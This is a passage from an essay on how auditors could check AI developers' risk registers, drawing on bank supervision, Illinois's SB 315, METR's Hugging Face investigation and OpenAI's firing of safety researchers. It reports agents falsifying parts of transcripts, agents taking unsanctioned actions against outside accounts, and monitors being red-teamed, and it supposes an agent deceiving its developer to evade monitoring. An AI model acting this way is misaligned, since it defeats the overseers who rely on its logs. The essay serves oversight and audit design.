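The developer can use this to forecast that if agents run for another 1.2 million hours next quarter, there will be between 1 and 16 events, with about 95% confidence. Treating the rate of 5 per million hours as exact would give a range of 2 to 11, which is too narrow because the rate itself is uncertain.

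A range of 1 to 16 is too wide to make a good alarm. If the true rate doubled to 12 events a quarter, the developer would have only a 10% chance of seeing 17 or more. The alarm threshold is therefore nine. At the old rate, chance alone would produce nine or more events in about 15% of quarters, so staff would sometimes cut off their agents unnecessarily. In return, they would have an 85% chance of noticing a doubling within one quarter. An auditor can check that the developer chose this balance before the quarter began, but can't say whether it is the right one.

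After a full year at the same rate, the developer would have 24 events and a narrower interval, from 3.2 to 7.4 per million hours, but it will probably have released a new model by then. If the new version had one event in its first 300,000 hours, its rate would be 3.3 per million hours, with an interval from 0.08 to 18.6, which is too wide to show an improvement. The entry has to name the model version, or a developer could quote the old version's long record as evidence about the new one.

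### An estimate that nothing can score

The highest and lowest biological estimates differ by a factor of 200, and even a decade without an attack would hardly favour either expert.

Even summarising the answers takes judgment. Suppose the seven experts said 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The median is 0.2%, but the average is 0.55%, and more than half of that comes from one person's answer. A developer that recorded only the median or the average could pick whichever it preferred, which is a good reason to record all seven answers.

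The experts may agree more about the safeguards than about the risk itself. If the same two people gave the top and bottom of both ranges, one thinks the safeguards cut the risk from 5% to 2%, a 60% reduction, and the other thinks they cut it from 0.02% to 0.01%, a 50% reduction. The developer could then reasonably report that its experts think the safeguards prevent about half the risk, even though they disagree about how large the risk is.

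*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems that lack scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. An auditor can catch a developer that skipped an agreed step, such as asking the experts again after a new test result, but cannot settle whether 0.01% or 2% is right. No one should take a clean audit of the biological entry to mean that the auditor has settled this.

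### Why not add them up?

If a board wanted one figure for total risk, the developer would have to convert both entries into money. At 5 events per million hours, 4.8 million hours a year would produce 24 events. If each cost $100,000, the yearly loss would be $2.4 million. If a biological attack did $100 billion of damage, the experts' range would imply an expected loss of $10 million to $2 billion a year. The total would be between $12.4 million and $2.0024 billion a year.

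Halving the agent events would cut this total by $1.2 million, too little to notice given how much the experts disagree. Replacing the expert who said 2% would cut the top of the range by $1 billion, because the next-highest answer is 1%. A manager with a target for the total would therefore gain far more by changing the panel than by fixing a control.

Adding the two risks together also hides which part of the total was measured. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS were similarly concerned about banks mixing imagined losses with recorded ones. A developer can safely add agent events across its products, since they share a unit and a definition. The board can divide a budget between the two risks without a total, by asking how another $1 million would change each one.

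### What an auditor could test

Some tests work for both entries, but they check different things.

| Test | Agent entry | Biological entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its sources | Count the events and add up the hours again | Work out the range and median from the written answers |
| Look for something missing | Search logs for unrecorded events | Ask everyone invited whether the file includes their answer |
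| Compare forecasts with outcomes | Every quarter | Only for side questions, such as the next model's test score |
| Check that a crossed threshold led to action | Compare the time of the alarm with the time that access ended | Compare the date of the test result with the date of release |

An auditor should focus on where the 6 and the 1.2 million came from, since the division is easy to check. The 1.2 million hours, for example, should exclude time when agents had no internet connection. In the biological entry, a missing answer can distort the result. If the developer had asked nine experts but left out two who said 3% and 5%, including them would raise the median from 0.2% to 0.5%.

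Finding unrecorded events is harder, because a random sample of logs will probably miss rare events. Suppose the 1.2 million hours consisted of 600,000 runs and the developer had missed six events. An auditor who read 6,000 runs would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of them. A 95% chance would require reading about 236,000 runs.

A second search by a different method gives a better estimate of how many events the developer missed. Suppose the auditor checks every run that contacted an unfamiliar website and finds five events, four of which the developer had already recorded. The developer's search therefore found 80% of the auditor's events. If the six events the developer recorded are also 80% of all events, the true total is about 7.5.

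This estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kind of event, such as one that the agent concealed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though all the changes observed were small. An auditor should therefore test the monitors as well as read their output. In an October exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

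One forecast says little about a developer's accuracy, but a developer with five countable risks makes 20 forecasts a year. If its 95% ranges are well calibrated, about one of the 20 outcomes will fall outside its range, and the chance of four or more doing so is less than 2%. The auditor should also check how wide the ranges are, because a developer could avoid misses by always forecasting between zero and 1,000 events.

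An auditor needs dates to check that thresholds lead to action. The change history shows whether anyone moved a threshold shortly before or after a model crossed it, as JPMorgan and Credit Suisse did with their limits. The history is useful only if staff can add to it but not erase it.

### How often did anyone check the banks?

In a 2008 survey, published in 2009, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision asked 42 banks who challenged each of the four inputs to their capital models. The second column lists the nearest AI equivalents.

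| Input at a bank | Nearest AI equivalent | Risk function reviewed it | Internal or external audit reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | A developer's own agent incidents | 95% | 93% |
| Losses at other banks | Incidents at other developers | 79% | 45% |
| Scenarios | Expert estimates of a biological attack | 93% | 83% |
| Business conditions and controls | Tests of filters and monitors | 81% | 74% |

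Auditors reviewed internal loss data at almost all of the banks, but they reviewed external loss data at fewer than half, including six of the seven Japanese banks and only five of the 20 in the European group. The Committee linked the low overall figure to the poor transparency of external data. An auditor of an AI developer would have the same trouble, because the developer can't open another company's logs.

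The figures for the risk function make the checking look more independent than it was. The Committee noted that the people who did the checking often also collected the loss data or helped run the scenario workshops, so some of them were reviewing their own work.

Audit coverage of scenarios was good, but 76% of banks also challenged them by comparing them with staff experience or expertise, which means checking one opinion against another. About 62% compared them with the other inputs, such as past losses, which the biological entry doesn't have.

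Only 36% of banks compared their indicators of business conditions and controls with other inputs, such as losses. A developer that skipped this comparison could keep rating a filter as strong without checking how many attacks had got past it. The Committee considered even the 74% audit coverage of these indicators too low. As with its questions about bias, the survey did not measure how thorough these reviews were.

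### Auditors on the payroll and auditors for hire

A developer's internal auditors could start checking the agent entry immediately, because they already work under the company's confidentiality rules and can see raw logs. But their employer sets their pay and decides what to publish. The Basel Committee also questioned whether bank auditors knew enough about operational risk to challenge the specialists. It accepted that experts might accompany the auditors, provided the challenge stayed independent of the people under review. That independence could be difficult to achieve at an AI developer, where the engineers who best understand the agent logs may well work for the team that runs the agents.

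The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Act deals with the more obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier-model safety, and must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit report must describe any significant departure from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls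 and explain the audit's methods, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a critical auditor may not get next year's contract. The developer can also insist that auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. An auditor who can't remove any data can still recompute a figure, but nobody else can repeat the work later. Within 30 days of the developer receiving the auditor's report, the public gets a summary and a redacted copy. State officials have an express right only to a redacted version.

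The audit's scope is a bigger limitation for registers. The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which require the developer to describe how it sets thresholds and assesses catastrophic risks. The Act doesn't require a probability. It does require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in machine-readable form, but a rating of "very low" is no more informative to an auditor in that form than in print.

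The Act also focuses on extreme harm, with the same severity threshold as California's SB 53. Most of the six invented agent events would fall well below it. They might count as critical safety incidents if an agent had deceived the developer to evade its monitoring and had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The audit could therefore cover the biological entry, whose estimate nobody can score, but leave out the agent entry, where the tests work best. A developer that wants credible figures would have to have its auditor check more than the law requires.

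An auditor may be hard to find. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the 2028 start gave the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise. About a year of that remains. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations that large developers would hire. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but it wouldn't stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

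### Governments and non-profits

A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, and for the biological entry, officials with security clearance could examine evidence that should not be published. But unless a law gives them access, officials have to ask for evidence like anyone else. In August, Representative Casar asked OpenAI for logs of its agents' security incidents. OpenAI's reply cited a conference presentation, a blog post and METR's investigation. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs.

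Outside evaluators can also add incidents to the count. An earlier letter from Representative Casar's office cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to the disclosure, agents running on an OpenAI model took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during the institute's tests. Such events belong in the developer's agent entry but may never appear in the developer's own logs, so an auditor should also ask outside testers for their records.

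METR has done much of the independent checking so far. However, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered auditing, because METR had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

METR's access has improved since then. It is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It accepted no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. It could probably have covered that cost from other sources, since donors had committed about $71 million to it in the preceding six months, but it depends on the companies for transcripts, which it could not have obtained elsewhere.

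METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of several developers, that its need for good relations with companies influenced the review's design, including a "silent exit" option for participants. If companies can drop out without readers finding out, the published reviews will tend to cover companies that expected to do well.

### What six days inside OpenAI allowed

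In the Hugging Face investigation, the terms of access limited what outside investigators could check. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, so the investigators could study what the agents did but could not test whether OpenAI had responded properly to the warning signs.

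OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report discloses. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings.

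Critics thought the terms were too restrictive. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting suggested the company might have limited the audit. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Others objected that the investigators could not run the main model involved and had used another model from the incident to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run the main model either.

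OpenAI originally offered the investigators two days, then twice invited them back, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they reported gaps. That is more than most companies have done for an outside reviewer, and readers can judge the result because the terms were disclosed. A register entry could let readers do the same by stating who checked it, what they asked for and what the developer refused.

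According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

An auditor with more access has more secrets to protect. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved in a project know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR reported two security incidents of its own in August, including the theft of a key to publicly available models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an auditor that holds several developers' secrets will attract more attackers.

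A developer could limit this danger in the biological entry by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public could see the range of estimates, the number of experts and whether the model had crossed a threshold. The auditor could see each answer and the reasoning behind it. Only a few government specialists would need the test questions themselves.

### Who may talk to the auditor?

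Auditors need more than documents, because they learn which logs to ask for by talking to the people who keep them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also been involved.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details in that statement. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also responded in an internal memo.

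The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they considered the official reasons pretexts and feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied both claims.

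An outsider would need to see the messages and policies to decide between these accounts. Each account points to a real problem for anyone designing an audit. A developer has to control what information it releases, since a careless message could reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. But if staff think a frank answer to an auditor could get them fired, they will say less, and the auditor may never learn which logs to check.

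Developers could reduce both dangers by agreeing on written rules with the auditor before the work starts. The rules would cover which employees may speak, what they must leave out and who decides in doubtful cases. The auditor could then interview staff without their managers present and list every request the company refused. The field for recorded dissent needs the same protection, because a security engineer who expects trouble for using it will leave it blank. An auditor could test that protection by asking, a year later, what happened to the people who filled in the field.
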